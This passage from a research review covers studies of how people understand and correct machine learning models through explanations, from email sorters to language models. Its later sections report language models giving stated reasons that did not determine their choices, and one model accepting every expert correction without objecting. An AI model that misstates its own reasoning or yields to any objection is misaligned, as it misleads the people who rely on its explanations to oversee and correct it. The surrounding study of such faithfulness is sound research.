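- a card stating that the program does not use the customer's gender, although the form asks for it

A third version let people sort the cards and see what the price would have been with other values, such as a cheaper car. A fourth combined the context with these tools. Bove analysed answers from 80 people with little knowledge of insurance or machine learning, divided evenly among the four versions. The participants had to advise a fictional customer about her price. They judged 22 statements about the explanation as true or false while using the screen, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

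| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Across all versions, people with context gave 15.49 correct answers and people without it gave 14.34. The difference was just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$), and the data are compatible with anything from no gain to about 2.4 answers. The effect on satisfaction was much clearer, with scores of 4.68 with context and 3.96 without it ($p = 0.0003$). According to the thesis's abstract, both context and exploration make explanations more intelligible, but that claim is stronger than the test of understanding supports.

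Even the small gain may partly reflect people reading the added text rather than gaining insight, because some of the statements concerned which details affect the price, and the text gave that information. Bove also notes that 80 people were too few to compare the three kinds of context with each other.

The exploration result matters more for correcting models. The third version showed how the program would price other cases, which is the information local explanations lack, and people enjoyed using it. Yet those who could explore gave slightly fewer correct answers (14.68) than those who could not (15.13), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bove points out that an earlier study found the opposite: interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. Insurance has a reputation for secrecy, so participants may have been pleased with any company that explained how it set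 its prices.

### Explaining a surprise

Background information may be more useful if it addresses a specific expectation. *Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) uses a program that decides which children get a place in a childcare centre. In the data, 54 per cent of children whose current childcare is good end up on the waiting list and only 11 per cent get priority, but the program gives priority to one such child.

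A basic explanation lists the conditions in the decision tree that led to this result. The alternative first notes that one might expect the waiting list, and gives the two percentages. It then adds that children with good childcare almost always get priority if their parents' employment is challenging and their health is average. The reader learns that a pattern in the whole population does not hold for a particular combination of features.

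Their program determines when to add such a passage by comparing how often each outcome occurs among all children with how often it occurs among those who share one feature. If the feature makes a different outcome more likely than the predicted one, the program flags the prediction as possibly surprising. It can also report that a seemingly important feature had no effect.

In the study, 41 people judged childcare decisions and 42 judged predictions about which customers would leave a telephone company. They saw the relevant percentages, guessed the outcome, learned the prediction and then compared a basic explanation with a longer version. Participants preferred the longer version in 112 of the childcare comparisons and the basic one in 45. For the telephone company, they preferred the longer version in 117 and the basic one in 78. In the remaining comparisons, they chose both or neither.

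The ratings, from 1 to 5, depended on whether the prediction matched the person's own guess:

| Task and statement rated | Prediction | Basic | With background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare: helps me understand the reasoning | As guessed | 3.20 | 3.61 |
| Childcare: helps me understand the reasoning | Different | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Childcare: willing to act on the prediction | As guessed | 3.41 | 3.64 |
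| Childcare: willing to act on the prediction | Different | 2.87 | 3.40 |
| Telephone: helps me understand the reasoning | As guessed | 3.35 | 3.45 |
| Telephone: helps me understand the reasoning | Different | 3.25 | 3.62 |
| Telephone: willing to act on the prediction | As guessed | 3.17 | 3.14 |
| Telephone: willing to act on the prediction | Different | 2.83 | 3.25 |

All the childcare differences are statistically significant, but only the last of the telephone company differences is. The longer explanations averaged 60 words and the basic ones 29, so length may account for part of the preference. It can't account for all of it, because people did not prefer every type of long explanation. When the telephone prediction was unsurprising and the extra text only explained why some feature had no effect, people preferred the basic version by 20 to 14.

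These are people's opinions of their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict the program's next decision. The rise in willingness to act is also ambiguous. In separate tests, the trees were right in 93 per cent of childcare cases and 80 per cent of telephone cases, so some surprising predictions from such a program will be mistakes. A person who disagrees with a mistaken prediction should object to it, but an explanation that makes the prediction seem reasonable could stop them from correcting the model. The study did not compare correct predictions with incorrect ones, so it can't show how often this would happen.

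In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues gave 89 people predictions about heart disease and let them choose follow-up questions. People who wanted to understand the program or change its prediction most often asked which changes would lead to a different prediction, while those who wanted to keep the prediction most often asked which changes would leave it the same. Both questions are about how the model would treat a slightly different case, so people evidently want this context when they can ask for it.

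### Facts the model never had

A model's explanation can't include information that was missing from its data, but the person using it may have this information or know where to find it. For example, to choose a treatment for a diabetes patient with a high predicted risk of heart disease, a doctor also needs to know what medical guidelines recommend, what other conditions the patient has and how recent the blood tests are. In *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models*, Chari, Acharya and colleagues (2023) used BERT and SciBERT, two early language models, to extract relevant passages from medical sources. A panel of experts then assessed whether doctors could act on the information in these passages. The researchers conclude that providing such context is feasible and beneficial, but the panel's opinion doesn't show whether doctors choose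 better treatments with it.

Sometimes the person already knows the missing fact and only needs a reminder that the model lacks it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) tested such reminders in an online experiment. The reminders changed how people combined the model's output with information the model could not observe, but did not necessarily improve their predictions.

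One possible reason is that people also need to know how much the missing fact matters. Suppose a program estimates house prices from size and location, and a buyer notices a new kitchen. Houses with new kitchens sell for 30,000 more on average, but 20,000 of this is because they tend to be in expensive streets. The estimate already accounts for location, so the buyer should add only 10,000. A buyer who is told only that the program has no data on kitchens can't work this out, and adding the full 30,000 would make the estimate worse.

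The person may also have used the relevant information already. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision only by giving the person information they have not yet used. The paper estimates this benefit for biopsy decisions, using a rule-based program to derive the human decisions from written X-ray reports. The features in the data could have added a good deal to those decisions, but the explanations alone added little.

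*ComplLLM* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), one obstacle to doing better is that people and language models tend to make errors in the same cases. If this is also true of people and the classifiers they correct, some of a model's mistakes will look right to the person checking them.

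None of the studies of added background let participants correct a model. They measured understanding, satisfaction and decisions, and improving any of these need not improve feedback. For example, a program may refuse a loan because of the applicant's debts, while a bank employee knows that an inheritance will soon pay them off and rightly approves the loan. But if the employee also strikes "debt" from the explanation, the program will learn to ignore debts even when applicants expect no inheritance. The employee should overrule this one decision but keep "debt" in the explanation, unless the bank can start recording expected inheritances for all applicants.

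## What people do when asked to correct explanations

In explanatory debugging, a program explains each prediction, and the user corrects the program by editing the explanation. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this approach with the email sorter EluciDebug in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). Their 77 participants had little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at filing newsgroup messages under hockey or baseball. The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones.

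### Editing an email sorter

Forty participants used the full version. For each message, it showed the words behind the prediction, in larger type if they strongly favoured one sport. It also showed how many messages each folder held, because this affected the prediction. A separate panel listed every word the program used. Users could remove words, add others, or drag a bar to change how much a word counted towards each sport. The program marked every prediction that an edit changed, and users could undo their edits. The other 37 participants saw no explanations and could only label messages.

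EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as separate evidence. It estimates the probability of word $w$ in messages about sport $c$ as

$$P(w\mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_{v} (p_{vc} + F_{vc})},$$

where $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in the training messages about that sport, $p_{wc}$ is normally 1, and the sum runs over all the words the program uses. Dragging a bar up raises $p_{wc}$, as if the word had occurred more often. Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and "goal" accounts for four of those occurrences. Its probability is 5/100, or 0.05. If the user raises $p$ for "goal" from 1 to 6, the probability becomes 10/105, or about 0.095. When the user labels more messages, the program adjusts $p$ so that the edit keeps its relative strength. This prevents the kind of forgetting that Slany describes.

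| Average per participant | Labels only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | – | 61 |
| F1 score with the program's short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score with all words, using labels alone | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the program (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short word list, people who could edit words got better results from far fewer actions. But the researchers had initially limited the program to ten words so that people could read the explanations. When they later retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled messages, ignoring the edits, labelling alone gave better results. Even the 47 labels from the full-version group gave a score of 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 those people had reached with their edits, so the edits seem mainly to have made up for the short list.

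In the test of understanding, participants had to say how the program would file 12 short messages on other sports, and why. The full-version group scored much higher on words that mattered only because they happened to occur in the training messages (6.8 out of 8, compared with 2.8). However, they could see a list of the program's words during the test, so part of their advantage may have come from looking up the answer.

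Neither group did well on questions about folder size. The full-version group scored 1.8 out of 8 and the other group 0.6, and most people in both groups answered none of these questions correctly. The full version displayed folder sizes with every prediction, so people can miss context even when it is on the screen.

### What people say in their own words

EluciDebug offered a fixed set of edits. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) let people write free-form comments to find out what they would say. The 36 participants, recruited online, judged whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only a profile of each person, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most influential features. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a barely trained model and 20 for a nearly finished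 one. The model learned from the labels but not from the comments.

The group with charts wrote 258 comments on explanations, of which 45 per cent contained too little information to use. The remaining 142 asked for a variety of changes:

| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Change a feature's weight | 81 |
| Remove or add a feature, or reverse its direction | 28 |
| Rank features against each other | 12 |
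| Consider how features combine | 10 |
| Question how the weights lead to the prediction | 6 |
| Remark on changes in the explanation | 5 |

Ghai and colleagues describe such feedback as incomplete, imprecise and varied. People who commented on weights typically mentioned only one feature. They wrote that a feature should count "somewhat less" without giving a number, and they differed widely in what they objected to. CAIPI only lets people remove features, so it could not have used at least 80 per cent of the 142 comments.

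One participant wrote that working hours were "not so important in farming, fishing". Kiefer and colleagues want experts to be able to express this kind of knowledge about links between features. Such comments were rare, but the chart may have discouraged them by showing each feature separately. What people wrote clearly depended on what they saw. Only one person suggested adding a feature that was not on the chart, and people who saw a prediction without a chart wrote mostly about occupation.

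The explanations also affected how accurately people labelled. People who had done well in a practice round labelled more accurately when they saw the chart than when they saw the prediction alone. Those who had done badly labelled less accurately with the chart and more often accepted a wrong prediction. Psychologists call this pull towards a suggested answer "anchoring". The evidence for it here is thin because each group had only 12 people. The models ended up about equally accurate in all three groups.

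The cases were also hard to label. People correctly labelled only 54 to 59 per cent of the uncertain cases that active learning selected for the nearly finished model, not much better than guessing. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, correctly labelled 75 per cent of the cases selected for the early model.

### Explanations with and without a chance to reply

EluciDebug's full version added explanations and new ways to reply at the same time, so its results cannot show which of them helped. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) varied them separately, again with messages about hockey and baseball. In each of two experiments, 180 online workers reviewed 20 messages. Half saw the three most influential words highlighted, and the other half saw only the prediction. Within each half, a third could not reply to the model, a third confirmed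 or corrected its label, and a third named three words that should count and the sport they indicated.

In the first experiment, which used a weak model, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to reply had the opposite effect. In the second, which used a strong model, neither clearly affected frustration. Many people also misunderstood how models learn. Among those who could not reply to the weak model, 53 per cent still expected it to correct an earlier mistake.

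The models did not change during the experiments. Afterwards, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to the model and measured its accuracy. They added the labelled messages to the training data, or raised the weight of each named word by 20 per cent for one sport and lowered it by 20 per cent for the other.

| Model | Before feedback | After labels | After named words |
|---|---|---|---|
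| Weak | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

People who had seen explanations improved the models by almost the same amount as people who had not, with differences below 0.2 percentage points. The groups were small, and with the weak model the results for named words varied so much that the study could have missed a true difference of about 1.5 percentage points. Explanations did influence which words people named. With the weak model, 28 per cent of the words named by people who saw explanations were also among the model's top three, compared with 21 per cent for people who did not. With the strong model, the figures were 52 and 40 per cent.

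The task was so easy that explanations could help little. Participants identified the sport correctly in more than 90 per cent of cases, were wrong in 1 per cent and were unsure in the rest. Anyone who knows the two sports can name useful words without knowing anything about the model. The explanations were also lists of single words, which Kiefer and colleagues criticise for lacking context, and the experiments did not test the effect of adding that context.

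### Trust after correcting a model

Correcting a model may change people's opinion of it, and people who distrust a model may stop using it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 153 people reviewed 90 photographs where a program had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. About half only said whether the boxes were right. The others also corrected them, believing the program was learning from this. In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes in advance, and the corrections did not affect them.

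People who corrected boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it easier to remember. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

A follow-up by the same team weakens this finding. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, first separated the act of correcting boxes from the belief that the program was learning. The belief made no detectable difference among the 107 participants. Those who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the program had changed, but the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless write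 in the abstract that giving feedback lowered both. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the follow-up was not an independent test.

Two further experiments used text, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 people from a university computing department. A classifier assigned 45 textbook passages to history or computer science and showed the five words that influenced it most. Some participants only reviewed the results, some corrected the labels, and some also ranked five words of their own. Correcting the words had no detectable effect on participants' trust, their estimates of accuracy or how relevant they found the model's words. All groups thought the classifier was improving, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

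Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a box feels like fixing an obvious mistake, while choosing words feels like teaching the program one's own view. This is plausible, but the face and text experiments differed in many other ways.

The text experiments could also have tested people's corrections. The researchers had deliberately reversed how the classifier treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that it counted them as evidence for history. They therefore knew which reasons were wrong, but they analysed only people's impressions, not how often people removed these words.

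### Local decision pitfalls

A correction can fix the case a person is looking at but make the model worse on others. Ghai and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Wu, Weld and Heer warn about such "local decision pitfalls" in choosing features for sentiment analysis (telling favourable texts from unfavourable ones). People concentrate on changing a few features, and the resulting model often fits some cases too closely and does worse on new ones.

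An invented example shows how this happens. A news classifier files 850 of 1,000 reports correctly. An editor finds a report about a flooded river bank under "interest", sees "bank" in the explanation and deletes the word. This corrects the flood report and seven similar ones. But another 30 reports, about central banks, were under "interest" only because of "bank", and the classifier now files them elsewhere. The total falls to

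$$850 + 8 - 30 = 828.$$

When the editor opens the flood report again, it is in the right place, so the correction seems to have worked.

The editor's reasoning about the flood report was sound, but the explanation did not cover the other reports. To avoid the harm, the editor would need to know about them and be able to enter a narrower correction, such as ignoring "bank" when "river" is also present. A system that only lets people delete words cannot accept this correction.

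EluciDebug let users check how many messages contained a word before adding it, see which predictions changed after each edit, and undo the edit. Kulesza and colleagues did not test word edits without these safeguards, so it is unclear how much harm the safeguards prevented. A global summary of the model's rules could also alert the editor to the reports about central banks. Neither remedy helps an editor who looks only at the current case.

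### The order of examples

People may also judge the same explanation differently depending on what they have already seen. Someone who sees many errors early on may distrust the model from then on, which psychologists call a primacy effect. In a recency effect, the most recent examples influence people's judgment more. A 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's correct answers first relied on it too much, while people who saw its errors first underestimated it. But those participants chose which examples to inspect and could not correct the system.

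*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested order effects on corrections with 713 people. The research team included Teso, who had helped develop CAIPI. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the region that had led a classifier to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the face. The classifier did not exist, so the corrections did not update any model.

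In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60 per cent of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second. For another it fell from 80 to 40 per cent, and for a third it stayed the same. People's final boxes covered an average of 76 per cent of the correct area when the classifier seemed to improve, 75 per cent when it stayed the same and 76 per cent when it seemed to get worse.

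The study found one small effect, on difficult photographs with misplaced boxes. People who had seen most of the errors early left their boxes overlapping the wrong position by 19 per cent on average, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. Seeing errors early may have made people slightly more sceptical, which helped in this case.

The second experiment tested order effects between sessions. Its 354 participants first judged 40 photographs in which 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the boxes were right, depending on their group. After a fictitious update, everyone judged the same 40 new photographs, with 60 per cent of the boxes right. People's boxes covered 78 per cent of the correct area in all three groups, and trust in the model did not differ detectably between groups.

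Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for explanatory interactive learning. The evidence is good for corrections like these, because the experiments were large and measured what people did as well as what they thought. The conclusion may not extend to explanations that are harder to judge. A person can see where a face is without knowing how the classifier works, but someone who has to guess how a model combines "short" and "term" may rely more on earlier impressions.

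Mistakes were much more common on difficult photographs, whatever the order. In the first experiment, people's boxes covered 88 per cent of the correct area on easy photographs and 62 per cent on difficult ones. Some people made correct explanations worse. When the box on a difficult photograph was already in the right place, the final boxes covered only 67 per cent of the correct area on average.

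### Three causes of poor feedback

People may give poor feedback because the explanation lacks context, because they make mistakes or are biased, or because the interface doesn't let them express what they know. These causes need different remedies.

The face experiments come closest to isolating people's own mistakes. Participants needed no information about the model to find a face, and they could place the box anywhere, so neither missing context nor the interface explains why they misplaced it. However, the researchers made mistakes more likely by blurring the photographs and setting a time limit.

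Smith-Renner and colleagues provide the best evidence about the interface, because they varied the type of reply independently of the explanation. Naming words improved the weak model by 9.7 percentage points, and giving labels improved it by 7.1. The more expressive interface explains only part of this advantage, since each person named about 60 words but gave only 20 labels. The size of the advantage also depends on the researchers' decision to change word weights by 20 per cent.

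The same experiments varied whether people saw an explanation and measured how useful their feedback was. Furby and colleagues similarly showed only some people where in the image a network had found each concept. But the added information didn't show how the features worked together in either case.

Most of these models had no links between features to show. Kulesza and colleagues, Smith-Renner and colleagues, and Honeycutt and colleagues used naive Bayes for their text experiments, and Ghai and colleagues used logistic regression. Both classifiers treat features as separate evidence, so these experiments could not have detected the harm that Kiefer and colleagues attribute to missing links between words, however many people took part. Kiefer's studies with readers had the same limitation, and the students in the CAIPI study did not make any corrections.

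Researchers could separate the three causes by using the two invented models that give "discount" and "rate" equal weights. The task would require both words, so the "either" model would need correcting and the "both" model would not. Each participant would get one model. Half of each group would see only the weights, and half would also read whether one word is enough for the model. Within each half, some people could only delete words, while the rest could edit the rule. Everyone would write down what they thought was wrong before making a correction.

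| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| People describe the fault only if they have read how the words combine | Missing context |
| People describe the fault correctly but can fix it only by editing the rule | The interface |
| People who know how the words combine and can edit the rule still leave the fault or spoil the sound model | The person's own error or bias |

Both the context and the type of reply have to vary, because people who can only delete words might understand the fault but be unable to fix it.

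## Explanations exchanged in conversation with language models

If the system took questions, an editor could ask whether a classifier needs both "discount" and "rate". *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) argued that people should be able to question an explanation and adjust its content. A dashboard with many charts does not meet this standard, because people can choose which chart to look at, but each explanation stays the same whatever they want to know.

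Sokol and Flach's own system, Glass-Box, explained loan decisions made by a decision tree, using voice or text chat. When an applicant asked "Why?", it gave the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income of £1,000 instead of £750. An applicant who could not earn more could ask for an explanation that left income out, and might learn that paying off two existing loans would also have reversed the decision. Sokol and Flach showed the system to researchers at a conference and to visitors at a public festival. These demonstrations gave them ideas for its design but no measurements.

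They also suggest letting people group the words of a text into phrases, such as "Forrest Gold", before the system explains it. However, this lets people adjust only the explanation, not the model, so the exchange is not mutual.

### Turning a question into a calculation

TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, answers questions about any classifier that works on tables. Suppose a doctor asks what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10:

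1. A language model translates the question into a query made up of simple operations: select the patients over 30, add 10 to their body mass index, predict.
2. An ordinary program runs the query on the classifier.
3. The program puts the result into a prewritten sentence. In this case, the share of patients with a prediction of diabetes rises from 53.2 to 69.9 per cent.

If the doctor then asks how important body mass index is "for these people", the system looks up the last selection and applies it again.

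The numbers come from the classifier, so the language model cannot invent them, but it can translate the question into the wrong query. The best translator produced exactly the right query for 76.8 per cent of 190 test questions about diabetes. The prewritten sentences offer some protection because they repeat which patients and changes the answer covers.

Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel with 45 health workers and 13 people trained in machine learning. Everyone answered five questions with it and five with a dashboard that had similar functions. Of the questions they completed, the health workers got 91.8 per cent right with TalkToModel and 66.1 per cent with the dashboard. The machine learning group got 100 and 62.5 per cent right. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

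The researchers supplied the questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient. The study therefore shows that conversation makes context easier to get once people know what to ask for, but it doesn't show that they would think to ask. This is a serious limitation for someone correcting a model. TalkToModel can describe groups of cases that the classifier gets wrong, but a doctor who asks about only one patient would never see those descriptions. One rule it found covered 53 patients over 30, and the classifier was wrong about 62.3 per cent of them.

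A question can also cover a range of cases. *REASONX*, a 2026 paper by State, Ruggieri and Turini, describes a tool that answers formal queries about decision trees and accepts the user's background knowledge as constraints. In their example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. Feature attribution would give the room and the heater separate weights for one cup. A query that fixes only the room temperature, at −10 °C, shows how the two features combine: the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. For other kinds of model, the tool needs a decision tree that imitates the model, and its answers are only as accurate as that imitation.

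### Questions that reveal a misreading

People ask about the gaps they notice in an explanation, but they may fill the gaps they miss with guesses. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a program that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score: feature weights, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how the score would change as one feature varied. The interviewers asked four questions about each explanation, including some that could not be answered from it.

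Participants rarely noticed when the answer was missing. All nine used the shape of a feature's curve to judge how much the feature had affected the current score, but the curve shows only what would happen if the feature changed. Four used the weights to judge what would happen if the applicant changed a feature. One of them reasoned that features with negative weights must be too low.

Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these misreadings, because people often used the other explanations to confirm what they already believed. This is a reason for caution about pairing explanations, which Xuan and Sokol had proposed a year earlier. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either, because it never told people how they had misread the first one.

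Explanation Navigator therefore treats a follow-up question as a possible sign that the person has read too much into the current explanation:

1. A language model works out what the person wants to know.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the question, using the researchers' notes on the purpose, workings and limits of each method.
3. If the explanation cannot answer it, the chatbot tells the person why.
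4. The chatbot then presents an explanation that can, which an ordinary program calculates.

In an online study with 316 people, about half saw feature weights and the rest saw curves. In each group, a third saw only the explanation with a short note, a third used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full version. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

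| Version | Weights: answerable questions | Weights: unanswerable questions | Curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot also gives another explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Scores on the answerable questions rose too, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". This is good evidence that a conversation can teach people the limits of an explanation. The evidence may not extend to other limits, because the chatbot's notes included the misreadings from the interviews and the test asked about much the same ones. The chatbot users also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. Some of the paper's overall scores do not match the figures in the table. For people who saw only the weights, the paper reports 49 per cent, but the table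 implies 44.

No group received the second explanation without hearing about the limits of the first, so the argument for step 3 depends partly on the nine interviews. Participants also did not correct the program. Someone who knows that word weights cannot show whether "discount" needs "rate" has a reason to check before deleting either word, but the study did not test whether people would check. The chatbot does not help a person who misreads an explanation and asks no questions.

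### Reasons in the person's own words

Conversation also gives people more ways to reply. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi et al., 2025) discusses how people could explain their own judgements to a machine. In one example, a doctor would not normally consider foot reflexes in a kidney case but does so because of the patient's unusual history. Neither CAIPI nor SemanticPush could accept this reason, because it depends on a link between facts that no list of words or topics contains.

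The system could also ask for missing context. Dix and colleagues imagine a program that detects when a person classifies two similar cases differently and asks about the apparent contradiction. The person might reply that some property is much larger in the new case. For example, an editor might file one report containing the word "bank" under "interest" and another elsewhere, then explain that the second is about a river.

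Dix and colleagues distinguish two effects of a reason given by a user. In the short term it can improve the current response, and in the long term it can become training data and change later responses. People can easily confuse the two when using a chatbot. An assistant that apologises and revises its answer may only be responding to a longer prompt. In that case its weights have not changed, and the next user will see the old behaviour unless the developer has stored and used the correction.

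Somebody also has to decide which cases a reason applies to. A recruiter may choose one candidate because of a PhD and many publications, and another because of industrial experience and large grants. Both reasons can be right, but neither is a rule for every candidate. A language model could turn such reasons into training examples, much as Slany had one write counterexamples, but it would have to guess which other candidates each reason applies to. Dix and colleagues suggest ways to use free text in training but report no tests of them.

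Mestha and colleagues tested exchanges in plain language, using the two-way intelligibility protocol and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. In one task, the model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, and a database of experts' reports stood in for the radiologist. In another, it planned how to make 20 drug molecules, and two real chemists each assessed its plans. The exchange was two-way intelligible for 19 of the X-rays, and for 19 of the molecules with one chemist and 17 with the other.

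These high figures are weak evidence that the model learned from the corrections. In 15 of the 20 X-ray sessions, it revised its answer at least once and never objected. Unlike a real expert, the simulated radiologist was always right by design, so accepting the correction was the correct response, and a model that accepted any objection could score just as well.

In the X-ray test, the model could revise an answer only if this improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases. Its performance rose as the exchanges got longer. The chemists' sessions had no such safeguard, and Mestha and colleagues found that the model could treat a chemist's reply as intelligible without performing any better.

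### Language models that explain themselves

In TalkToModel and Explanation Navigator, a language model describes a separate classifier, and ordinary programs calculate the explanation. This explanation can have all the weaknesses of feature attribution, but it has a known connection to the classifier. A language model that explains its own answer does so without such a calculation, generating the reasons in the same way as any other text.

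Suppose a language model classifies the Bank Board report as "interest" and explains that the Board has changed the discount rates on its short-term notes. This explanation contains the links between words that Kiefer and colleagues found missing from LIME's list. But the model could have written it from its knowledge of English, even if the word "rate" alone had determined the classification. The explanation would then include context that the model didn't use to classify the report.

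One way to test a model's account of itself is to see whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If it rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the explanation has removed a third of the errors and the gain is 0.33. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The gain was between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. The observers were five other language models, so the study does not show how much people would learn.

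The explanations were therefore informative, but mostly not because the models had special knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and roughly nine tenths of the gain remained in all five model families. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent.

The remaining tenth suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. Training may strengthen this access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained this way explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, concludes that this access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable.

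Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were worse than none, leading all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A person who disputed the stated principle would have been correcting a reason that did not determine the choice.

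It is unclear whether more capable models will solve this problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their answer would change. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger Qwen models did better, but they saw no clear trend among the proprietary models.

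### Checking a reason before correcting it

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is a missing fact, a person can test that reason by supplying the fact. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models answer questions by choosing among short profiles and explain why they rejected one. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not have this effect.

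The overall results were less clear. In 387 cases with four profiles to choose from, cases in which only the requested fact made the model switch were 3.6 times as common as cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with six profiles, or with three other models. In the strongest result, the irrelevant sentence made the model switch more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the person has supplied what the model needed. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

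The real cause may also be something that neither the model nor the person would mention. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code in which a function called with 10 and 2 returns a random value from 2 to 11. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range from 2 to 10 or so. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

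A user who saw the wrong range would correct the arithmetic. That would fix the answer for this function, but the model could make the same mistake with another function that has misleading names.

Tools that read a model's internal activity did not make such causes easier to find. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to a language model that had to predict whether an edit would change another model's behaviour, and none improved its predictions. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour. But in one tool's output, only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Kiefer and colleagues' objection to word lists applies here too, since the output gives the parts without the relation between them.

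After a correction, the person also needs an up-to-date explanation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how its answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint. The training examples described the model's original behaviour, which shifted somewhat during training. When the training also kept the behaviour close to the original, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 63 to 82 per cent of the cases where the old and new behaviour differed, depending on the task. Without this constraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. A person who corrects a model and then asks for its reasons may therefore get an explanation of how it behaved before the correction.

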